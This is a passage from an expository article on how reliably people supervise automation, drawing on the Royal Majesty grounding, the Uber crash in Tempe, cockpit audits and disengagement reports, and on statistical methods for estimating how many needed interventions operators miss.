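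Forcing may be useful even where it doesn't improve decisions. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making doctors diagnose independently could preserve their skills, though consultations would take longer. They also doubt that individual doctors are the best people to notice a failing system. A hospital or manufacturer can compare the AI's results across thousands of patients and detect a decline that no single doctor has enough cases to see.

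### Handing the task back

None of these remedies has done much for the operator who stops watching. Switching the automation off now and then is more promising. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tried this in the three-task flight simulation from the 1993 experiments. Participants worked for three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second, some took over the engine gauges for ten minutes and then handed them back to the automation.

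All groups detected few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some participants then took over the gauges manually for a period, while the automation kept running for the comparison groups. Those who had taken over detected significantly more failures afterwards than before. This benefit did not depend on whether everyone in a group took over at a fixed time or only those who had been monitoring badly.

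The manual period may have reminded people what a malfunction looks like, or just broken the monotony. The comparison groups had no interruption, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The result fits the finding that people watch automation more closely when its reliability varies. A scheduled manual period is a much safer way to create variety than letting the automation fail.

Regular manual work would also address Bainbridge's worry that operators lose the skill to take over. But while the automation is off, the operator loses its help, including its ability to catch malfunctions that a busy person would miss. In this experiment it was off for ten minutes out of 90. An airline can schedule those minutes for a quiet part of the flight, but a hospital that switches off its cancer-detection software for one patient in nine has to decide which patients go without it.

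## What accident and incident records show and leave out

In most of the experiments, researchers knew about every error because they had planted it. Nobody has a complete list of the errors that occur at work. Evidence about missed interventions there comes from accident investigations, which reconstruct a few cases in great detail, and from reports and logs, which cover many more cases in little detail.

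### The *Royal Majesty*

On June 9, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the cable to the ship's satellite navigation (GPS) antenna came loose about an hour after departure (*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, 1997).

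The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed without correcting for drift caused by wind and current. The receiver, in a chart room behind the main console, chirped for one second and from then on displayed "SOL" and "DR". The autopilot kept steering by its positions as if they still came from satellites. Wind and sea pushed the ship west, and about 33 hours after the switch it ran aground near Nantucket, 17 nautical miles off course. The accident injured nobody but cost about $7 million in repairs and lost revenue.

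Three officers took turns on watch. The table lists the chances they had to discover the error.

| Time | What could have revealed the error | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
| From 13:11 on June 9 | "SOL" and "DR" on the GPS display | Read positions off the same display every hour without noticing the letters |
| Whole voyage | Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system | Made no systematic comparison with GPS |
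| Last hour or so | The depth alarm, which would have sounded over the shoals | Had left it at its harbour setting of zero |
| 18:45 to 19:20 on June 10 | A buoy on the radar | Took it for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes without seeing it; it was probably another one, 15 miles away |
| About 20:30 | A yellow light, then high red lights that ships in the lanes can't normally see | Acknowledged the lookouts' reports and did nothing |
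| 20:42 | A radio call from a fishing boat, giving the ship's true position | Did not answer |
| By 21:45 | The next buoy failed to appear | Told the captain, twice, that it had appeared |
| After 22:10 | Blue and white water straight ahead | Acknowledged the lookout's report and did nothing |
| 22:20 | The ship veered suddenly | Took over the steering by hand; the ship ran aground five minutes later |

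The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but this check could not have revealed the fault. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plot agreed with the autopilot even when both were wrong. They also relied on an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate. That alarm had usually sounded during earlier, brief losses of signal. This time both positions came from dead reckoning based on the same compass and speed readings, so they matched and the alarm did not sound. The NTSB connected this with Wiener and Curry's 1980 warning that operators may come to rely on a backup alarm and stop watching the primary display.

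Some of these chances were better than others. Investigators know in hindsight that the red lights were on Nantucket, but the second officer had a convincing map that showed the ship in the shipping lanes. The NTSB considered it reasonable that he did not respond to the fishing boat's call, which conveyed no urgency and came between conversations in Portuguese. It was more critical of how he handled the missing buoy and the lights. He would have seen the island if he had set his radar to a range of 12 miles instead of 6.

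The officers' own accounts would have been a poor guide to what happened. The chief officer testified that he compared GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. The ship must have been more than ten miles off course by then, and the NTSB found no sign that the Loran-C was faulty. The second officer admitted that he had not seen the buoy he reported to the captain, but had "checked the GPS and was on track".

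### The crash in Tempe

In the other case, a camera filmed the person who failed to intervene. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the automation made a mistake. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

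| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve, 243 feet away from the point of impact | |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | |
| 1.2 | Identifies a collision course; holds back braking for one second, without an alert | |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and prepares to slow down gently | |
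| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |

The software reclassified the pedestrian several times and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers had also decided that it should not brake hard if braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it, and they relied on the operator to brake in those cases.

The operator needed to intervene, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. But her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The alert came far too late to help her. Her last-moment turn of the wheel switched off the automation, so a log of takeovers would list it as an intervention.

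Nothing in her earlier record suggested a problem. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a performance reward a few months earlier. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, and nothing happened. Four minutes later the system signaled that it was switching off, and she took over within three seconds and logged the event.

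Uber had video of every trip, so it could have found out how the operator worked, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched her videos. Managers checked videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible infraction, and kept a record only when they found an infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Calculating a rate from that number would require knowing how many videos the managers watched.

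The same gap makes it hard to judge the NTSB's explanation that her distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency. This is plausible, since the automation had driven her around the route many times. But investigators had no figures for how often her colleagues looked away, or how she behaved when she had to drive herself.

The company had removed other safeguards. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Its automation also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

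### How harm selects the cases

Both failures came to light because they ended in accidents. In calmer weather, the *Royal Majesty* might have drifted so little that the crew reached Boston without learning that they had misread their instruments. Investigators know about the 26.5-second glance in Tempe only because they reviewed the whole video after a fatal crash.

In general, a missed intervention gets into accident files only if it does harm, and a successful one gets into a log only if someone records it. A harmless miss usually gets into neither. Suppose operators need to intervene 1,000 times and fail to do so 300 times. If one miss in 100 causes an accident, the accident files contain three misses. If operators log half of their 700 successful interventions, the logs contain 350. The true miss rate is 30%, but the two records combined would give a rate of 0.8% (three misses in 353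 occasions), and the accident files alone would give 100%.

*Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes two flights that show how similar recorded and unrecorded cases can be. In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 climbed out of Cyprus with its pressurisation system set to manual. The pilots did not notice and lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and the automation kept flying the aircraft until the fuel ran out. On the other flight, an ordinary one with an observer in the cockpit, the first officer forgot to put the pressurisation system into flight mode, and the pilots missed the wrong setting during two later checklists that covered it. This setting may have been less dangerous than the one on the Helios flight, but the checks failed in much the same way. The error would probably have gone unrecorded without the observer.

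Other kinds of field record can capture some of the cases that accident files leave out. The table compares three of them.

| | What it counts | What it cannot count | Share of errors undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary aviation reports | Events that someone noticed and chose to report | Errors that nobody noticed or reported | Unknown |
| Cockpit observation audits | Errors that an observer saw, whether or not the crew did | Errors that the observer also missed | 45% to 82%, including errors the crew may have noticed but let pass |
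| Disengagement reports | Occasions when a test driver took over or the automation handed back control | Errors after which nobody took over | Unknown |

### Voluntary reports

NASA's confidential reporting scheme, whose early reports brought the word "complacency" into this field, accepts accounts of events that did no harm. Pilots and controllers can describe what they were thinking and what distracted them, which a flight recorder does not capture. Researchers can use the reports to identify the kinds of failure that occur. Jones and Endsley, for example, used them to trace many monitoring failures to distraction by other tasks.

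The reports can't be used to calculate how often people miss errors, because someone has to discover an error before anyone can report it. A crew that flies at the wrong altitude may report this after a controller points it out, so the scheme includes some errors that the crew missed, but none that everybody missed. It also leaves out errors that people noticed but didn't report. If the number of reports doubles in a year, pilots may be making more mistakes or may have become more willing to admit them.

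People's reports may also be inaccurate. After the Tempe crash, the operator told investigators that she had been using the car's built-in tablet just before the impact, but the tablet's data showed that she had not. A confidential scheme gives people less reason to mislead, but they still can't report something they never noticed.

### Observers in the cockpit

The Line Operations Safety Audit, which researchers at the University of Texas began to develop with Delta Air Lines in 1994, uses observers because they can note errors that the crew never notice. An observer sits in the cockpit on regular flights and records each error, who made it, whether anyone detected it and what came of it. The premise is that crews make errors every day and what matters is how they manage them (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003).

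The airline has to promise that no pilot will suffer for what the observer sees. Merritt and Klinect (2006) warn in *Defensive Flying for Pilots* that crews otherwise put on an "angel performance". Even with that promise, some pilots probably take more care than usual, which would make the recorded error rates too low. The audits are voluntary, and airlines don't have to share the results with the American aviation regulator, according to its guidance (FAA, *Line Operations Safety Audits*, 2006).

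Merritt and Klinect summarise observations of more than 4,500 flights at 25 airlines. Crews made at least one error on about 80% of flights and averaged about three per flight. They missed or did not respond to roughly 45% of the errors. About a quarter of all errors led to another error or put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude.

These numbers suggest how much the other records leave out. At three errors per flight, with 45% undetected or unanswered, an airline with 1,000 daily flights would have about 1,350 such errors a day. NASA's scheme received about that many reports from all of American aviation in its first three months. The gap is very large, though the comparison is loose because observers record many minor errors that no pilot would bother to report.

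#### Why the undetected share varies

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, found that crews let a much larger share pass. Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights at three airlines and recorded 899 deviations from the prescribed procedures. Crews corrected or discussed only 18% of them. Dismukes and Berman also cite an earlier audit in which crews caught 36% of errors and a simulator study in which they caught 63%.

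The share of deviations that crews catch depends heavily on what the observer counts. Berman recorded every deviation from procedure, however small, and counted 15 per flight instead of the usual three. More than 200 of the deviations were callouts that a pilot made late or left out, such as announcing that the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude. A busy pilot may sensibly skip that callout to answer a controller. But excluding all the callouts raises the share caught only to about 22%, so they are not the main reason it is so low.

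Crews were much better at catching some errors than others.

| Type of deviation | Caught | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry on the autopilot's control panel | 14 | 18 |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 25 | 33 |
| Wrong setting of aircraft systems | 32 | 62 |
| Late or missing callout | 12 | 211 |
| Failure to verify something | 1 | 113 |

Mistakes with visible consequences are easier to catch. A wrong autopilot entry soon turns the aircraft the wrong way, but a skipped check changes nothing unless something else is wrong. Rank also seems to matter. Captains caught 27.9% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, while first officers caught 12.1% of the captains'.

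That difference may have more to do with speaking up than with noticing. Berman and Dismukes acknowledge that from the observer's seat they could not tell a pilot who had missed a colleague's error from one who had seen it and kept quiet. The 82% that crews did not catch therefore includes errors that somebody noticed. But the list leaves out any errors that Berman himself missed, which are probably the ones the crew were least likely to notice.

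#### What the audits say about automation

Most of the errors in these audits were the pilots' own, so the figures measure how well one pilot catches another's mistakes, including wrong instructions to the autopilot, rather than how often pilots miss failures of automation. The 67 occasions when pilots were not monitoring the aircraft are more relevant to complacency. For example, some were looking elsewhere as it began to turn or level off. These lapses happened most often when the autopilot was flying, which Berman and Dismukes took as a sign of over-reliance on automation.

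An observer can see where a pilot's head is turned but not what the pilot takes in. One captain looked straight at a switch that was off and answered that it was on. The observer noticed the error because the answer was wrong. If the switch had been on, the same inattentive glance would have looked like a proper check.

Dismukes and Berman traced what each deviation led to on about half of the flights. Of these deviations, 89% had no discernible effect beyond slightly weakening the safeguards, 9% put the aircraft in an undesired state, and 2% led to further deviations. These results reflect well on the safeguards as a whole, but they also mean that pilots seldom find out that a check has failed. On one flight, the first officer transposed the digits of a heading and the captain did not check it, so the observer spoke up to avoid a possible conflict with other aircraft after takeoff.

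### Disengagement reports

Companies that test self-driving cars log disengagements, which occur when the automation hands back control or the test driver takes over. California began requiring annual reports of these in the mid-2010s. Its rule covers failures of the technology and takeovers needed for safety, so each company has to judge which takeovers were necessary. Arizona had no comparable safety requirements for cars with an operator on board when Uber was testing in Tempe.

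In Uber's system, two icons appeared on the tablet for ten seconds when an operator took over. According to the NTSB, the operator was supposed to press "Critical" if the situation had been potentially hazardous and "Autonomy" if the car had only behaved oddly. The label in the record therefore depended on a quick judgement by someone who had just taken control of a moving car. Some "critical" takeovers may have been needless, because nobody can observe what the car would have done if the operator had not taken over.

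Missed interventions are the larger gap. If the car makes a dangerous mistake but the driver doesn't react and nothing happens, there is no disengagement to report. The car's sensors may have recorded the mistake, but someone has to look for it. Uber regularly reviewed road-camera footage to improve its software but seldom reviewed footage of the operators.

Judging a self-driving car by how rarely its drivers take over is risky, because the count leaves out errors the drivers miss. Suppose a car makes 100 correctable errors a year. In the first year, its drivers catch 90 of them. In the second year, the car makes 100 errors again, but the drivers have grown used to it and catch only 50. Reported disengagements fall by 44%, which looks like an improvement in the software, but uncorrected errors have risen from 10 to 50.

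## Estimating how many needed interventions are missing

The number of times operators step in depends on how often the automation goes wrong and on how well they watch it, so a short log of interventions can mean good automation or poor supervision. Software companies have the same difficulty with inspections, in which colleagues read a document or program to find its defects. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes companies that compare the number of defects found with past averages, taking an unusually high count as a sign of a poor document and an unusually low one as a sign of a poor inspection. But an excellent document also produces a low count, and a bad document can produce an average one if the inspectors read it carelessly. If a company sets a minimum and a maximum instead, inspectors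 may be tempted to stop once they have found an acceptable number.

### Correcting the record

To interpret a log, one needs the catch rate, which is the share of needed interventions that operators make in time (one minus the miss rate). If operators needed to intervene *N* times and their catch rate is *c*, the log should contain about *N* × *c* warranted interventions, meaning ones that corrected a real error in time. Dividing by the catch rate recovers *N*:

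needed interventions = warranted interventions on record ÷ catch rate

Suppose a log contains 30 interventions, and reviewers conclude that 24 were warranted and six overrode correct output. An auditor also planted 20 failures, which the log excludes, and operators caught eight of them. The catch rate is 8 ÷ 20 = 40%, so operators needed to intervene about 24 ÷ 0.4 = 60 times, and about 36 of those interventions are missing.

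Twenty planted failures give only a rough catch rate. The 95% confidence interval for eight out of 20 runs from about 19% to 64%, so the number of needed interventions could be from 38 to 126. If the auditor had planted 200 failures and the operators had caught 80, the range would be about 51 to 72. Neither range allows for mistakes in judging which interventions were warranted. If the reviewers had judged 28 of the 30 interventions warranted, the estimate would have been 70.

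Operators who forget to log some of their interventions cause a different error. If they catch 40% of failures but log only half of those catches, the log contains 20% of the needed interventions, and dividing the logged count by 0.4 gives half the true number. The auditor can avoid this by counting a planted failure as caught only if the operators logged it in the usual way. The formula then gives the right number of needed interventions, but operators successfully made some of the interventions missing from the log.

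The formula doesn't help when the log is empty, because it gives zero whatever the catch rate. Operators who catch 40% of errors will miss five in a row about 8% of the time, so the log can be empty even when several interventions were needed. The formula also leaves out any kind of error that operators never catch, because these errors add nothing to the log however common they are.

### Planting failures

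Many airports plant artificial threats every day with a system called threat image projection. It inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags, and records whether the security officer reports it. An officer who reports the threat learns immediately that it was artificial and examines the image again without it.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million of these planted images, which 728 officers saw over four years at a European airport. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, so the study shows how far one can trust a catch rate based on planted failures. It doesn't measure how well people supervise automation, because the officers searched the bags without automated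 explosive detection.

Officers who caught more planted images also did better in the 1,184 covert tests, so the planted images are useful for comparing officers or tracking their performance over time. But officers caught a smaller share of the real items, 79%, than of the planted images. An airport that assumed a catch rate of 90% when the true rate was 79% would estimate that officers missed 11 items for every 100 they caught, instead of the actual 27.

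#### How hard the planted failures are

Planted images are easier to catch partly because some of them look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta et al., 2022), 51 officers rated 600 planted images from an airport where the average catch rate was 88%. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Of the images showing loose items in trays, 65% had at least one of these problems, compared with 8% of those in which the software had put the threat in a bag or suitcase.

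Realistic failures can also vary widely in how hard they are to detect. According to the statistical model that Buser and colleagues fitted to the covert tests, an average officer at a given checkpoint would find about 82% of guns in the simplest tests and 35% in the most complex. Nobody knows which of these tests a real smuggler's bag would resemble.

Software testers had this problem with a method proposed by Mills, which estimates the number of real defects in a program by planting artificial ones before testing and measuring the share that testers find. Briand and colleagues report the objection that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. The estimate can depend heavily on which defects are planted. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with programmers, participants corrected the easiest silent defect in nine of 12 cases and the hardest in one of 12. With 24 warranted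 interventions on record, the first catch rate implies 32 needed interventions and the second 288.

An auditor can reduce this uncertainty by planting several kinds of failure, correcting the record for each kind separately and adding up the results. Suppose operators catch 90% of one kind of failure and 20% of another. If the log contains 18 warranted interventions for the first kind and six for the second, operators needed to intervene about 18/0.9 + 6/0.2 = 50 times. The auditor still has to think of every kind of failure that matters.

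#### What planting changes

Planting failures also makes failures more common. At the airport in Buser and colleagues' study, 2.9% of bags contained a planted threat, far more than contain a real one. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so airports use planted images partly to keep officers alert. The measured catch rate therefore applies to officers who know that planted threats are coming, and it would probably fall if the airport stopped planting them. An officer who suspects a bag and learns that the system planted nothing in it may also wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

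The airport's data do not measure needless interventions. Officers reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid, and the system did not separate these rejections from false alarms. An officer who rejected every bag would therefore have a perfect score. An auditor of a decision aid can guard against this by also checking how operators treat a sample of output known to be correct.

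Measuring one person takes many more planted failures than measuring a whole team. Buser and colleagues calculated how many images each officer must see before differences between officers' scores mostly reflect skill instead of luck. About 100 were enough for a rough comparison in the earlier years. The precision they consider ideal for decisions that affect an officer's job required 481 images on average, more than the 345 an officer typically saw in six months.

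In other workplaces, planting errors can be dangerous. A hospital that inserts a wrong dose into a real patient's record has to remove it before a nurse acts on it, whether or not the doctor notices. Live audits can therefore use only errors that somebody can reliably withdraw.

### Replaying cases

A company can estimate missed interventions without planting errors by having someone re-examine output that the operator accepted. Suppose the log with 30 interventions covers 1,000 decisions, so the operator accepted the other 970. A reviewer re-examines 200 of those, chosen at random, and finds seven errors that the operator could have corrected. Applying that rate to all 970 gives 970 × 7 ÷ 200, or about 34 missed interventions, with a 95% range of about 14 to 69.

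These are real errors in their natural proportions, but the reviewer had to check 200 cases to find seven. If operators missed one error in every 10,000 decisions, a sample of 200 would almost certainly contain none. Reviewers also miss errors, and if this one finds only 80% of them, the true number is nearer 42.

The replay has to give the reviewer the same information that the operator could have obtained, which is difficult when the outcome is already known. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 women whose breast cancer was found after a normal result and before their next screening. They classified 17% of the cancers as missed. Another 22% had shown small but significant signs, 20% had shown only vague signs, and 41% had shown none.

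The share of these cancers counted as missed could be 17% or 39%, depending on whether a reader should have acted on small signs. Both figures may be too high, because the reviewers knew that every woman had cancer, and faint marks are easier to notice when one expects them. A fairer review would mix these images with those of healthy women and not tell the reviewers which were which.

#### Checking mostly the interventions

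Organisations often review the cases in which an operator intervened but seldom review the others. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. In cancer testing, for example, patients with abnormal results usually have a further examination that shows whether they have cancer, but patients with normal results usually do not. If researchers calculate the test's accuracy only from patients who had the further examination, they leave out most of the cancers the test missed.

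Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Some then have a biopsy, which settles the diagnosis.

| | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers in biopsies | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

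Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan appears to have caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. The Begg–Greenes correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, cancer was as common in those without a biopsy as in those with one. The last column gives the estimated number of cancers, 100 × 50 ÷ 75 for abnormal scans and 400 × 5 ÷ 40 for normal scans. By this estimate, the scan caught 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

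The same calculation works for operators if an intervention takes the place of an abnormal scan and an acceptance the place of a normal one:

errors let through = outputs accepted × (errors in the accepted outputs that reviewers checked ÷ accepted outputs that they checked)

Verification bias is common even in published research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. A company will have the same problem if its staff review every override but only the acceptances that lead to complaints.

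The correction depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected catch rate would have been 77%, and with none it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected rate of 100% because the few women with negative tests who were examined further included no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced the rate to 70%.

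The estimate also depends on how doctors chose which normal results to check. They are more likely to order a biopsy for a patient who worries them, so the 40 patients in the example may have been more likely to have cancer than the other 360. The correction would then overstate the number of misses. Reviewing a random sample of accepted output avoids this problem, though the sample must be large enough to contain several errors.

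### Waiting for the outcome

Some missed errors eventually reveal themselves. Breast screening programmes count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment is due, and use the count as a measure of quality. From it they calculate sensitivity, which is a catch rate:

sensitivity = cancers detected at screening ÷ (cancers detected at screening + interval cancers)

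*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) used this measure in the Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and was followed by 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, a sensitivity of 80.5%. Standard reading by two radiologists found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 and was followed by 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, a sensitivity of 73.8%.

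The small difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, so most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers that AI-supported screening found. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. If all of the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 were overdiagnosed, sensitivity with AI support would be about 76% after excluding them. This assumption is extreme, but it shows that a catch rate can rise without much change in the number of harmful misses.

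An interval cancer may have been invisible or absent at the time of screening, so it isn't necessarily a missed intervention. According to *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*, reviewers in the British screening programme classify about 20% of interval cancers as missed. If that share applied to standard reading in Sweden, radiologists would have missed 0.35 visible cancers per 1,000 women while finding 5.0, a miss rate of about 7%. Using the 39% from the review of 46 cancers would give 12%, and counting every interval cancer as a miss would give 26%. These figures are only illustrative because the programmes differ, but the estimated miss rate varies almost fourfold depending on which interval cancers count as missed.

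None of these figures measures how often radiologists miss the AI's errors. To calculate that rate, researchers would have to pick out the cancers the AI failed to mark and count how many the radiologists found anyway. Trials and hospitals can do this if they keep the AI's output for each patient along with the final decision.

Following outcomes takes time. Gommers and colleagues had to wait up to two years for the interval cancers to appear, and by then a hospital may be using a different version of the software. Many errors also never produce a noticeable outcome. A pilot's skipped check usually does no harm, and a loan applicant whom an algorithm wrongly rejected never gets the chance to repay.

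### Comparing two reviewers

Two reviewers who look for the same errors independently can estimate how many they both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later check what share of a second catch is marked. In an audit, the errors reviewer A finds correspond to the marked animals, and those reviewer B finds to the second catch.

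Suppose A finds 24 errors, B finds 20, and 12 of these are the same.

| | B finds it | B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A finds it | 12 | 12 |
| A misses it | 8 | ? |

B found 12 of A's 24 errors. If B is just as good at finding the errors that A missed, B's catch rate is 50% for all errors. B found 20 in total, so there are about 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40. In general, if A finds *a* errors, B finds *b* and both find *m*,

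total errors = *b* ÷ (*m* ÷ *a*) = *a* × *b* ÷ *m*

Together the reviewers found 32 different errors, so about eight are left. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) reaches the same result from the table. If the reviewers work independently, the ratio of the two cells in the top row should equal the ratio in the bottom row, so the unknown cell is 12 × 8 ÷ 12 = 8.

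An operator can serve as reviewer A. The 24 warranted interventions in the log then count as A's findings, and a second person reviews the same 1,000 decisions without knowing where the operator intervened. With these numbers, the operator's catch rate would be 12 ÷ 20 = 60%.

The formula is unreliable when the overlap is small, and it fails if the reviewers found no errors in common. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman, (*a* + 1) × (*b* + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1, reduces this problem. Here it gives about 39.

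#### When both reviewers miss the same errors

The method assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, which is seldom true. Suppose there are 60 errors, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding any of the 30 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding any of the 30 hard ones. On average, each reviewer will find 27 errors, and 19.5 of those will be found by both. The formula then gives 27 × 27 ÷ 19.5, or about 37. This estimate is too low because the reviewers found mostly the same easy errors, and the large overlap makes them look more thorough than they were.

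Reviewers can also influence each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes studies that compare hospital records with disease registers to estimate how many cases both have missed. The doctors who code a diagnosis are often the ones who report it to the register, so a case in one source is more likely to be in the other, and the estimate comes out too low. Researchers need at least three sources to test for this. In an audit of AI output, two reviewers who both see the AI's explanation may make the same mistakes, which would also make the estimate too low. If reviewers specialise in different kinds of error, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

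Briand and colleagues tested how much these problems matter in practice, using inspections in which software professionals at NASA read specifications with a known number of defects. One specification, for a cash machine, had 29. The capture-recapture estimates tended to be too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, they recommended a version that accounts for some defects being harder to find than others.

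El Emam and Laitenberger were more optimistic about two inspectors, but they asked an easier question, which was whether a document needed another inspection. In their simulations, Chapman's version was good enough to help with that decision, and it did better than the usual practice of never inspecting again. An estimate can be too low and still show that many errors remain. If the estimate from two reviewers is that eight errors are left, it is safer to treat eight as a minimum than to reduce it.

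### Miss rates in the experiments

A company with no measurements of its own can still consult the experiments. The table gives the share of the automation's errors that people failed to correct, and a comparison where the researchers had one.

| Task | How often the automation failed | Missed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine gauges, with two other tasks (Parasuraman and colleagues) | 12% or nearly half of malfunctions | 67% | 18% when reliability varied |
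| Air traffic radar (Thackray and Touchstone) | 2 of 24 conflicts | 12.5% | 10% without the aid |
| Automated highway (de Waard and colleagues) | Once | 50% | None |
| Students' simulated flights, aid silent (Skitka and colleagues) | 6 of 100 events | 41% | 3% without the aid |
| Airline pilots' simulated flight, no alert (Mosier and colleagues) | Sometimes | 55% | None |
| Aircraft icing, wrong advice (Sarter and Schroeder) | On some of 20 approaches | 89% (stalls) | 30% without the aid |
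| Life-support system, wrong diagnosis (Manzey and colleagues, first experiment) | 1 of 19 faults | 43% | 7% without the aid |
| The same system (second experiment) | Once or twice | 12.5% | None |
| Mammograms, unmarked cancers (Alberdi and colleagues) | 20 of 30 cancers unmarked or wrongly marked | 79% | 54% without prompts |
| Mammograms, cancers the AI missed (Taib and colleagues, in Sánchez) | Unusually often | 61% | 29% without prompts |
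| Prescribing, no warning of the dangerous drug (Lyell and colleagues) | 3 of 6 patients with alerts | 78% | 49% without alerts |
| Clinical recommendations (Choudhury and colleagues) | 11 of 21 | 50% | None |
| Heart sounds, last block (Schlicker and colleagues) | 10 of 10 | 42% | Lower in answers given before the AI's |
| Python code, silent defects (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 2 of 6 tasks | 61% | None |

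Averaging these percentages would be meaningless. Some are the share of people who missed a single failure, and others are the share of failures that each person missed. The icing figure counts stalls, some of which the pilots may have been unable to prevent. The researchers also partly determined the results by choosing the errors, often ones that were difficult but not impossible to catch.

It makes more sense to compare the miss rate with that of people who faced the same problem without automation. The difference measures the harm that automation does when it fails. Seven rows have figures for this comparison. In the radar task, where students had been told to back up the aid and had nothing else to do, the difference is under three percentage points. In the other six rows, it ranges from 25 to 59 points. But a company that wants to know how many errors get through needs the whole miss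 rate, which includes errors that people would have missed without automation.

#### From the laboratory to the workplace

Miss rates at work could be lower than these because professionals often have help from colleagues and other alarms. They could also be higher because professionals encounter failures far less often than the participants did.

Figures from real work make very low miss rates hard to believe, although they mostly concern people's own searches rather than their supervision of automation. Airport officers missed 21% of the items in covert tests. El Emam and Laitenberger cite a literature review in which software inspections missed 43% of defects on average. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, German screening missed about 30% of breast cancers even with two readers per mammogram, though some of those cancers were probably invisible. The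 observers who flew with airline crews saw them miss or not respond to about 45% of errors.

A miss rate between about 20% and 80% is therefore plausible for errors that an operator has to look for. This range is a judgement from very mixed evidence, not a confidence interval. The rate can be lower for errors that quickly become obvious, such as a wrong turn by the autopilot, and higher for very rare or subtle ones. A safety case that assumes operators will catch 95% of the automation's errors needs its own measurements to support that number.

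If operators missed 20% to 80% of the needed interventions, the log with 24 warranted interventions implies that between 30 and 120 were needed. The audit with 20 planted failures gave a range of 38 to 126, which is hardly narrower than this guess. An audit with 200 would narrow the range to about 51 to 72, if the planted failures were as hard to catch as the real ones.

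## When the absence of an intervention is read as approval

Missed interventions can also distort what some robots and AI agents learn from the people who supervise them. If a person takes over, the learning program treats what the robot was just doing as bad. Most of the time nobody takes over, and many methods treat this as a sign that the behaviour was acceptable, even when the supervisor missed a mistake.

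### How machines learn from takeovers

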